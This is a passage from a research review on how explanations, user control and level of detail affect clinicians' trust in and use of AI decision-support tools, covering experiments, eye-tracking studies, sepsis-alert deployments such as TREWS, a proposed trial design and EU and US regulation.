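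The next study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), varied control instead. Its participants were 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees who had cared for patients with diabetes. They all saw both kinds of explanation and had ten minutes to improve the diabetes program, retraining it as often as they liked. The data had known problems, such as implausible zeros and far more patients without diabetes than with it.

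Half of the participants edited the data manually, choosing which inputs to keep and setting upper and lower limits for their values. For the other half, the system detected possible problems and proposed corrections, which participants could review and accept with a click.

Of the manual group, 84% made the program more accurate than it had been at the start, compared with 67% of the automated group. That is about 31 people against 25, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The accuracy scores themselves give stronger evidence. From the reported test statistic, U = 1,054, and the group sizes,

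1,054 / (37 × 37) ≈ 0.77

so a randomly chosen person from the manual group would end up with a more accurate program than one from the automated group about 77% of the time. The manual group needed many more clicks, but did not retrain the program significantly more often.

Trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither increase was significant, and the change did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.896). The same calculation gives 0.49 for the change in trust, where 0.50 would mean no difference. People who achieved higher accuracy didn't trust the program significantly more.

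Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the level of control doesn't significantly affect trust, but their study can't support such a general claim. With 37 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 standard deviations or more. It also didn't compare control with no control, since even the automated group decided which corrections to accept.

Another problem is that participants answered the first trust questionnaire after watching tutorial videos, when they already had access to the explanations and the tools for editing them. If simply having the tools raised trust, much of the increase could have happened before the first measurement.

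Understanding improved significantly in the manual group but not in the automated one. However, the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that editing data by hand improves understanding more.

### Fear of damaging the data

Some people in the manual group were uneasy about having so much control. One warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky" with medical data. Some also became sceptical when their changes made the program less accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend letting users undo changes, having the users' co-workers approve them, and combining manual editing with automated checks.

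Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that giving users control over training data could introduce bias or fit the program too closely to its data. A user who excludes patients over 80 may raise the program's average accuracy while making it less suitable for those patients. Ten minutes of repeated retraining also encourages people to keep any change that raises the score, even though it may not work as well on new patients.

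Automated checks also miss some errors. A program that looks for outliers, duplicates and missing values would probably accept the after-breakfast glucose readings that one clinic had recorded as fasting values, because each number is plausible. A nurse who knows how that clinic works might notice the mistake.

The same applies to the data quality score on the dashboard, which participants in both groups found reassuring. One said that a low score would make them rely on their own judgement. The system described in *EXMOS* can calculate this score by giving equal weight to each type of problem it detects, and labels any score above 80 as good. Data full of mislabelled glucose readings could still get a high score, and users who relied on the score would trust the program for a poor reason.

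### Why changing the outcome may matter more than changing the explanation

People who can change a program's output don't have to believe it is always right, because they can limit the damage when it is wrong. An adjustable explanation may help someone notice a mistake, but it doesn't let them avoid the consequences. In the mushroom experiment, people practised with an editable chart and then had to delegate decisions to the program without being able to see or change its answers.

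Control can increase use without increasing trust. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, people who could change the forecasts were much more likely to choose the model, but the researchers found no notable differences in confidence. People may have found the model safer to use without thinking any better of it.

Changing an output is often easier, too. Users can lower a forecast by 2 percentiles without knowing how the model works, but they need that knowledge to choose weights for a counterfactual search, a task that students in Kölmel and colleagues' experiment found frustrating. Correcting a model is even harder to compare with either, because users do the work now and any benefit comes later, often for other patients.

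None of these experiments compared adjustable explanations with adjustable outputs on the same task, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast. Dietvorst and colleagues also got their clearest results by comparing adjustable forecasts with an unattractive alternative in which people had to accept every forecast unchanged. A better test would give one group adjustable explanations, one group adjustable outputs, one group both and one group neither.

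### When more compliance is harmful

Greater compliance is good only if the program makes better decisions than the person would have made. If a control leads people to hand over *n* more decisions, then

change in correct decisions = n × (program's accuracy − person's accuracy)

where both accuracies refer to those particular decisions. Suppose a nurse is right about 75% of her patients, whatever their age, while the diabetes program is right about 85% of middle-aged patients and 60% of older ones. If she follows it for another 100 middle-aged patients, she makes about 10 more correct decisions. If she follows it for another 100 older patients, she makes about 15 fewer.

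Dietvorst and colleagues' participants benefited from using the model because it was clearly better than they were. The hiring experiment measured only how far people moved towards the recommendation, so it is unclear whether they benefited. The experienced colleague who had supposedly checked the recommendations also didn't exist. This raises the concern that an employer could get staff to follow a program more closely by saying that someone had verified it, even if the check was careless or never happened.

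Narrow limits on changes carry a similar risk. Suppose a hospital lets nurses adjust the diabetes program's estimates by no more than 2 percentage points. If the program gives 34% for the patient whose steroid tablets had raised his blood glucose, the nurse can lower the estimate only to 32%, and the program still recommends the prevention course. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. In their experiments, almost as many people chose to use the algorithm with a limit of 2 as with a limit of 10, so nurses' willingness to use the program wouldn't show that the limit was wide enough.

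## Level of detail and clinicians' acceptance of AI tools

A hospital that lets nurses override the diabetes program still has to decide how much explanation to show them first. It could give everyone more detail, tailor the explanation to each profession's work, or let each nurse or doctor choose. Evidence for one of these policies isn't necessarily evidence for another. Clinicians might accept a program more readily with a long explanation than with none, but still have no use for a button that switches between long and short. If they like the button, it may be because it led them to the version that suited them, which the hospital could have given them from the start.

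### Giving everyone more detail

The most favourable result comes from an experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, in which 63 clinicians each used three versions of a decision support tool. One version gave only the tool's result, another added a SHAP explanation, and the third added both SHAP and a clinical interpretation.

| Average | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
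|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use it frequently (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.63 | 4.08 |
| Easy to use (1 to 5) | 3.60 | 3.94 | 4.17 |
| Unnecessarily complex (1 to 5) | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Adding SHAP raised clinicians' wish to use the tool by about 0.7 standard deviations, and adding the interpretation raised it by almost 0.6 more. Clinicians also moved further towards the tool's advice. They found the fullest version no more complex than the bare result, so the extra material doesn't seem to have burdened them in the way cognitive load theory describes.

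But adding a clinical interpretation changes the kind of explanation as well as the amount. For the diabetes patient, SHAP shows that blood glucose added 11 percentage points to her risk. An interpretation might add that her reading is high enough to justify a repeat test. A nurse might do just as well with that sentence and no chart, but the experiment didn't test the interpretation alone. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which describes a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. If so, the interpretation may have worked by helping clinicians understand the chart.

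Trust also rose without a significant change in behaviour among the 20 clinicians from surgical departments. Their trust score rose from 25.1 to 30.9, but the weight they gave to the advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58. Among the 14 clinicians from emergency departments, that weight rose from 0.43 to 0.83. These groups are too small to show that surgeons really differ from their colleagues, and a higher weight does not necessarily mean better decisions. Still, a hospital that had measured only trust would have expected the surgical staff to follow the tool much more than they did.

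Other experiments with clinicians are less encouraging. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast images with help from a program that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians judged ten images without help and then ten with each of four versions of the program:

1. The program gave only a diagnosis: healthy, benign tumour or malignant tumour.
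2. It added a probability for each diagnosis.
3. It added the estimated location of the tumour.
4. It showed which parts of that location it was more and less confident about.

More explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. However, everyone used the versions in order of increasing detail, so practice and tiredness increased along with it. Practice could have hidden some harm from the extra detail, and tiredness could have caused a decline that seemed to come from the detail.

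In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted the Centor score, a standard checklist for sore throats, more (4.95 on average) than an AI tool with a feature attribution (4.62) or a version that displayed figures on the AI's performance (4.65). Trust did not differ significantly among the AI versions, so the clinicians may have preferred the checklist because they already knew it. According to the paper's title, the AI improved accuracy, so it was useful despite the lower trust.

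*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found no significant effect of explanations on satisfaction, trust or understanding. By contrast, 11 of the 12 cardiologists in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* agreed that a report combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust. Those cardiologists saw no version without the report, so they could have sincerely agreed and still have given the same trust rating without it.

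Greater acceptance can also be the wrong goal. DHInsights (2026) describes a Nature Medicine study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions, some with only an AI prediction and some with added explanations, including text from a language model. In some situations the explanations appeared to do more harm than good, possibly because they were too persuasive.

### What the reviews count

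For *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke (2024) screened 778 articles and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Five reported a rise, three reported no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation.

These counts don't show how likely explanations are to increase trust. The largest of the five studies that reported a rise was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan. Physicians who found AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use AI, but a survey can't show that explanations caused the trust. Of the three studies that found no effect, one had only two physicians and mainly developed a way to measure trust, and another used 13 radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten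 studies.

Most of these studies also compared some explanation with none, or one type with another, so they give little evidence on whether a clinician who already has a short explanation would accept the tool more readily with a long one. The clearest hint comes from a study of chemotherapy prescribing with 41 practitioners, which reported that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them". The practitioners were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when it explained them, but the explanations didn't help them spot incorrect recommendations.

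A newer review, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, discusses ten studies on explainability, many of which reported that physicians trusted a system more when it could explain its outputs. In one of the studies, a physician was comfortable with a psychiatry tool partly because its recommendations were never a surprise. That comfort may have come from agreeing with the tool rather than from the quality of its explanations.

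Rosenbacke's review included only studies that measured practising clinicians' trust, and its search ended in March 2023. The review of 82 user studies by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues used wider criteria, and its search ran until May 2024.

### Evidence from outside medicine

*The Transparency Paradox* reports an experiment in which 557 business students made decisions for an organisation with recommendations from an AI. Students who got detailed reasons rated their own autonomy lower on average (3.73) than those who got minimal explanations (3.84). The difference is small (d = 0.19), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.36 if the groups were equal in size.

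One possible explanation is that a complete argument leaves the reader with less to decide. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) reports a similar worry from an intensive care doctor, who was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and wanted to see the data and then decide. But that doctor objected to the recommendation, not to detail itself. A long list of evidence may affect autonomy quite differently from a long argument for a conclusion.

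The students kept their positive attitudes to AI despite feeling slightly less autonomous, so the experiment doesn't suggest that detail lowers acceptance. The effect on autonomy also disappeared among participants aged 23 to 25, and since most clinicians are older, it may not apply to them.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts explaining AI models' outputs, such as a SHAP plot of one patient's risk of death. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised people's rating of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained the most.

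In the statistical analysis, perceived understanding accounted for 0.24 of the 0.26-point increase in trust. But people rated trust and understanding with a single question each, on the same page, so anyone who liked the text could have rated both higher. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people understood the charts better, and they acknowledge that the analysis can't establish the cause.

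The text also gave people new reasons to trust the AI. Beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, it said that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That would make many people more confident whether or not they could read the heatmap. A hospital that adds such text should separate the sentences that explain a patient's result from those that advertise the tool.

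### Matching detail to the person

If people need different explanations, group averages can hide both benefits and harms. Rosenbacke describes an experiment in which annotations on X-rays showed what the advice was based on. The annotations improved diagnosis among 117 physicians in internal and emergency medicine but not significantly among 106 radiologists, who presumably already knew where to look. Trust barely changed in either group.

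Giving specialists less detail and everyone else more doesn't work when only specialists can understand the details. Researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany about a planned tool for detecting early cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and fat, in people with lung cancer. They showed the clinicians a sample SHAP explanation listing measurements from scans, such as the volume of fat around the torso or the state of a particular hip muscle. Seven of the 13 had said that an explanation was essential. But only two felt able to use this one to judge whether the AI was right, and both worked in nuclear medicine, the specialty that produces such scans.

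The clinicians who would talk to the patients could not use the explanation. Making its list of muscles longer or shorter would not have helped. They needed different content, perhaps the patient's weight loss and appetite, which this model did not use. Seven clinicians had said at first that they were familiar with the measurements, but several turned out to know only the names, so asking them whether the explanation made sense would have produced a misleading answer.

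Clinicians' need for explanations changes from one patient to the next. Six of the intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed said it depends on how complex the patient's condition and the decision are. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when a tool suggests where to put a patient than when it helps to tell pneumonia from another lung disease. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are first learning to trust a tool, and less as they get to know it. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians mostly looked for explanations when the AI's prediction differed from their own judgement.

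A setting based on a clinician's job can't account for how much detail they want from one patient to the next. For example, a diabetes nurse may want a one-line explanation for nine patients and every input for a tenth whose estimate looks wrong.

Very little research tests whether matching explanations to clinicians works. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared three types of explanation for a program that predicts whether a COVID-19 patient needs hospital care. It divided ten clinicians by specialty and experience, leaving two or three in each combination.

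In *Is More Always Better?*, Chatti, Guesmi and colleagues (2022) built a system that recommends Twitter posts to researchers based on their publications and explains each recommendation at three levels of detail. The basic explanation highlighted the user's interests in the post in colour and gave a similarity score. The intermediate one was a heatmap of how closely each interest matched each keyword, and the advanced one showed the steps of the calculation. Thirty-one people rated all three levels.

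People who seldom worked with charts trusted the explanations more as the detail increased, while those used to charts trusted the intermediate explanation most. People who enjoy demanding thinking were the least satisfied with the advanced explanation, although a designer would probably have chosen it for them. Their comments suggest two reasons. The print was too small to read comfortably, and the explanation used the same example values for every post, so people who wanted to study it closely found that it told them little about their own recommendations.

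These patterns are weak evidence for matching. Chatti and colleagues tested six personal characteristics against seven kinds of rating, which makes 42 tests. Six were significant, with p-values between 0.030 and 0.048. If no characteristic mattered, about two would be expected by chance. None would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests, which would require a p-value of about 0.001.

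Related papers from the same group add less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Input or Output* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2021) reports that the effect of detail depends on which part of the system an explanation covers. *Explaining User Models* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2022) examines personal characteristics again, also with 31 people. Some of these results probably come from the same people, since participants in *Is More Always Better?* rated six explanations and that paper analyses only three.

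### Letting people choose

Of the 26 people who commented on the different levels of detail in Chatti and colleagues' study, 23 found it helpful to choose how much they saw. Five participants wanted only one explanation, and one of these wanted the system to work out which was right.

*Interactive Explanation with Varying Level of Details* (Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 14 students and researchers about a later version of the system, which recommended scientific papers. All 14 wanted to keep control over the explanations. Six said the advanced level gave them the best sense of trust, six chose the intermediate level and two the basic one, so offering only one level would have denied more than half of them the one they trusted most. Eight said the intermediate level was enough for deciding whether a paper was relevant.

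This is a good argument for offering several levels, but it doesn't show that choosing between them raised trust or satisfaction, because nobody used a version without the choice. The interviewers also asked a leading question: how much controlling the level of information had influenced people's satisfaction. The system also let people control its output by adding or removing interests and seeing new recommendations immediately, and at least one participant had this in mind when praising the feeling of control.

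*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) had a larger sample (170 people) and found that more interactive explanations raised trust and perceived explanation quality. Interaction may also have given participants more information, as in the experiments that let people change a program's inputs.

Eight of the clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a paper about cardiovascular risk, wanted to combine several types of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default and counterfactuals after a click. Five also said that building trust requires continuous use, which a single session with a prototype can't provide.

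*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* offers a little evidence about what happens when explanations are optional. In that study, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of AI-generated rosters. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied (correlation 0.46). Looking may have made them more satisfied, or they may have been more willing to look because they already liked the system. Rosters also affect nurses' own lives, so nurses have more reason to examine them than to examine most patients' risk estimates.

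None of this evidence isolates the effect of letting clinicians choose how much detail they see. Searches found no randomised trial that gave clinicians access to the same information and varied only who chose the level of detail.

### A trial that would separate the three

Researchers could run such a trial with the diabetes program. They would need a short explanation that gives the estimate and its two main reasons, and a long one that adds to this every input, its contribution and the time of each measurement. They would randomly assign participants to four groups, separately for nurses and physicians.

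| Group | Nurses see | Physicians see |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed short | Short | Short |
| Fixed long | Long | Long |
| Assigned by role | Short, described as the nurses' version | Long, described as the physicians' version |
| User-chosen | Either, and can switch at any time | Either, and can switch at any time |

The roles are based on what ventilator nurses and physicians asked for in interviews, and a pilot should test whether they suit diabetes care. People in the user-chosen group should have to pick a version before they see the first patient. If the program opened with the short version by default, people who never touched the button would not have made a choice.

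Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers would show them both versions and ask which they prefer. All participants would next assess eight patients using only the program's result and rate the tool. They would then assess 24 patients with their group's version, giving a decision before and after seeing the program's advice. The program would be wrong about eight of these 24 patients. For four of those eight, only the long version would include the clue to the mistake, such as a wrongly entered age.

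Finally, each person would assess six more patients, for a total of 38. For these six, the program would stay closed unless they opened it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 clinical participants judged 20 chest X-rays under each of several conditions, so the workload is realistic.

The researchers should measure acceptance by clinicians' willingness to use the program, based on several questionnaire items, and by how many of the last six patients they opened it for. They should also report how often clinicians followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, with separate figures for mistakes that only the long version of the explanation reveals. Measuring trust, distrust, felt control, workload and time would help explain the results.

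Three comparisons matter most:

- **Amount:** the fixed long group against the fixed short group.
- **Match:** whether the long version helps physicians more than it helps nurses.
- **Choice:** the user-chosen group against the fixed long group, since both can see everything.

Comparing physicians' and nurses' responses to the long and short versions is a more sensitive test of matching than comparing the role-assigned group with the others. If physicians gain 0.4 standard deviations from the long version and nurses gain 0.4 from the short one, the difference between the professions is 0.8. Assignment by role, however, beats either fixed version by only 0.2, because half of the people in each comparison see the same explanation in both groups, as nurses do when the fixed version is the short one. The role-assigned group is still useful, because it shows whether people accept a version more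 readily when the hospital tells them that it suits their job.

With three main comparisons, the usual 5% threshold would give too many chances of a false result. Dividing it by three changes the 15.7 in the sample-size rule to 20.9. The first rating of the tool brings the number back down, because it accounts for some of the differences between people:

people per group ≈ 20.9 × (1 − r²) / d²

where r is the correlation between a person's first and final ratings. The table assumes that r is 0.6.

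| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54 | 216 |
| 0.4 | 84 | 336 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 596 |
| 0.25 | 215 | 860 |

An effect of 0.3 seems a sensible target. Adding SHAP explanations where there had been none raised willingness to use the tool by about 0.7, and choosing between two explanations will probably raise it less. With the same 149 people per group, the trial could also detect a difference between the professions if each gained 0.3 from its own version. Recruiting about 600 clinicians would take several hospitals, since even the X-ray experiment had only 223. With 336 clinicians, the trial could still detect an effect of 0.4.

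The question about preferences would then let the researchers separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting a suitable version. If half of the participants said at the start that they wanted the long version, about 75 people in the fixed long group would get their preferred version by chance. The researchers could compare them with the 75 or so in the user-chosen group who had the same preference. If those who could choose were clearly more willing to use the program, the choice itself would have value. If the two groups were about equally willing, the hospital could ask each clinician once, when installing the program, and leave out the button. With 75 people per group, though, this comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or more.

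The number of planted mistakes each group catches matters just as much for the hospital's decision. If the group that chose its explanation length liked the program best but missed more mistakes than the group given only long explanations, the hospital should put the clues to those mistakes in the short version before offering anyone a choice.

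## Whether people use the controls: interaction logs, eye tracking and hospital deployments

People can catch a mistake through a long explanation only if they read it. The slider experiment by Kölmel and colleagues and the data-editing experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues both counted people's clicks, but they also asked people to explore. In ordinary use, people have to fit reading an explanation around everything else they have to do.

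### Seconds per explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare explanation formats and ended up studying whether people read them. Participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice from the student's records, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. Depending on the group, the suggestion came with no explanation, with coloured highlights on the records, with a bar chart or with a written explanation. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. The analysis covers 283 participants.

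In the second of two rounds, which used the bar charts and texts, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the instruction. Across the study, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases.

The 87% probably overstates how inattentive people were. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and the researchers later judged that they had hidden it too well. Some participants may also have read it but ignored it because it told them to give an answer they knew was wrong.

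People took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means they look least carefully when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

Spending longer didn't clearly help people tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Those who saw text explanations took about four times as long as those who saw none, and were more likely to switch. Among people with text explanations and no experience of AI, participants switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are only descriptive. The text and bar chart explanations also came from the second round, which used a different AI, so the format may not be the only reason for the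 difference.

Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on harder cases. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, slightly below the 73% someone would have scored by always following the AI without reading any explanations.

Adding an explanation may not make clinicians spend much longer on each scan. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimating gestational age from scans took 17.2 seconds per image with the AI's prediction alone and 19.6 seconds with an explanation added, a difference that was not significant. Either the explanations were easy to take in or few clinicians studied them, and we can't determine which from the timings alone.

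### Where intensive care doctors looked

Eye tracking can at least show whether someone looked at an explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive care doctors with eye-tracking glasses while they treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor examined a mannequin and its charts, then prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then showed doses presented as an AI's recommendations, along with four explanations, and the doctor could change the prescription. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, making four safe and two dangerously high or low.

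The glasses recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance. The average fixation lasted at least 135 milliseconds wherever the doctors looked, so they spent at least 13 seconds on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and at least 10 seconds when it was safe.

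Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation. But if 94 and 75 are averages for each explanation, as they appear to be, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. It is safer to conclude that the study found no clear evidence of extra attention to the explanations than that there was none.

The number of fixations on the explanations was not strongly related to how far doctors moved towards the AI's doses, whether those doses were safe or unsafe. Where doctors looked also didn't match their opinions of the explanations. They rated the explanation that listed influential training examples 1.4 out of 4 for usefulness, compared with 3.2 for explanations in general, but it drew the most gaze of the four relative to its size on the screen. It contained a lot of text, so doctors may have needed longer to read it.

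Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, report the decisions of all 38 doctors in the experiment, including the half without usable eye-tracking data. Asked whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically, doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where a doctor asked for a second opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. The abstract compares this 92% with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes requests for a second opinion, so the contrast looks slightly too strong.

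Doctors didn't look back at the patient's monitor or chart more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already chosen their own doses, so a wildly different recommendation was probably enough to warn them. A subtler error might not stand out.

The experiment also gave doctors little reason to consult the explanations, which were identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each patient's advice. The results therefore can't show whether doctors would find and use a clue that the advice was unsafe if an explanation contained one.

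### What hospital records count

The best-documented clinical tool is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which warns staff that a patient may have sepsis. It puts an icon beside the patient's name in the hospital's record software. Clicking the icon opens a page where a clinician can see the measurements behind the alert and confirm or dismiss it. Stars mark the most important measurements, which the system identifies by replacing each value with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes.

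Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, analysed records from five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. TREWS raised sepsis alerts on 31,591 patient visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 28,243 of these (89%) and confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of those (38%). Two of the researchers stand to earn money from the company that licenses the technology, but the counts come from the system's logs.

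Nearly everyone who entered an evaluation must have had the starred list in front of them, because it was on the same page, but the logs don't show whether they read it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals and found that lack of time limited their use of features such as the importance of each measurement. The clinicians didn't think that understanding the system's logic for one patient would change their decision. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved, hearing from colleagues and seeing studies of it.

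They did value being able to question the developers and have the display and the sensitivity of the alerts adapted to their setting. This form of control would not show up in a log of individual clicks, because developers can make such a change once for a whole department. TREWS also had a button for sending questions to the team, but neither paper reports how often anyone pressed it.

Clinicians used their power to dismiss alerts, and sometimes they were wrong. In Henry and colleagues' log study, clinicians dismissed the alert for 712 (29%) of the 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a prompt evaluation and went on to have a substantial course of antibiotics. Some dismissals may have been reasonable at the time, since clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients without the key symptoms. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night.

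Response rates elsewhere look far lower. *Alert to Action* reports that staff at 14 hospitals run by the American health system Ochsner Health acted on 8.7% of sepsis alerts in March 2022 and 12.2% in September. It places that rate in the top tenth of all users of Epic, a widely used health record software. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's own sepsis model in 2023.

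| Tool | What staff did | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Entered an evaluation | Patient visits with an alert | 89% |
| Ochsner Health's sepsis alerts | Took action | Alerts | 8.7%, later 12.2% |
| Epic Sepsis Model, one health system | Acknowledged the alert | Alerts | 13% |

Part of the gap may come from whether each rate counts alerts or patients. If the diabetes program shows eight alerts about one patient and a nurse responds only to the last, she has responded to 12.5% of the alerts but 100% of the patients. TREWS may still have done much better than the others, but we can't tell from the table by how much.

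All these figures concern the alert, not the explanation behind it. Data from two other tools come closer to measuring use of explanations. CONCERN uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients will deteriorate, and hospitals using it logged every time someone opened its detailed prediction screen. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) found no significant difference in openings by patients' sex, race, ethnicity or language. Patients' risk of dying in hospital was about 36% lower with CONCERN than with usual care. That comparison tested the whole system, so it can't show that opening the detailed screen helped.

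The other tool predicted which patients with COVID-19 would do well. Staff could see its scores in a column in their patient lists or in a summary report on one patient. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* counted 1,122 lists with the score column and 3,374 openings of the report over three weeks in 2020. Staff may have opened the report for other information, and the totals don't show how many chances they had to open it. Use of the column seems to have grown as the team publicized it, which suggests that staff will change a display setting if they are told about it.

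It would be much more useful if hospitals published how often their program displayed an estimate, and for what share of those estimates staff expanded the explanation, changed a setting, overrode the advice or sent feedback. Of these figures, the TREWS papers report only the dismissals. Vendors could compare these rates across many hospitals, and Ochsner's claim to be in the top tenth implies that someone already compares hospitals' responses to alerts.

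### Why the first screen carries most of the burden

Without those figures, designers should assume that many people will never open the second level. The number of mistakes an explanation helps to catch is roughly

mistakes caught = wrong estimates × share of explanations opened × share of clues noticed

Suppose the diabetes program makes 100 wrong estimates, and the explanation for each contains a clue to the mistake. If the clues are on the second level, which nurses open for 10% of patients, and nurses notice 80% of the clues they see, they catch 8 mistakes. If the clues are on the first screen, nurses catch 40 mistakes even if they notice only 40% of the clues.

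The real loss could be worse, because nurses won't open the second level at random. Like Spillner and colleagues' participants, they will probably move on quickly when the program's output matches their own judgment. If a nurse already expects a high risk, a mistyped age that raises the estimate will stay hidden behind a button.

The first screen should therefore show any implausible input, the program's certainty and the main reason for its estimate. This can fit with what clinicians want. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of hospital staff's views, found that they preferred simple charts, factors ordered by contribution, and the patient's own results beside the prediction. The TREWS page similarly puts its stars where clinicians have to go anyway.

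A better default than showing everything on the first screen is to keep that screen short and have the program open the relevant detail itself when an input looks wrong. Showing everything would bring back the clutter that ventilator nurses objected to, and staff who ignore most alerts will also learn to ignore a warning that appears for every patient.

Defaults matter for generation control too, because many nurses will never change the settings. Their version of the counterfactual search should hold age fixed by default, while the team that checks the program for age bias needs a version that can vary age.

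### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can interpret the output, override or disregard it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and report serious incidents. The high-risk category includes AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, but as of late 2026 the duties don't yet apply to those devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for them, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

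In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely primarily on them. Since January 2025, a federal rule has also required certified health record software to provide information about the predictive models it supplies, such as how developers trained and tested them. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping that requirement. The same rule requires the software to let users send feedback on decision support based on clinical rules or guidelines, but not on predictive models like the diabetes program. Neither the act nor the rule requires software to let users adjust an explanation.
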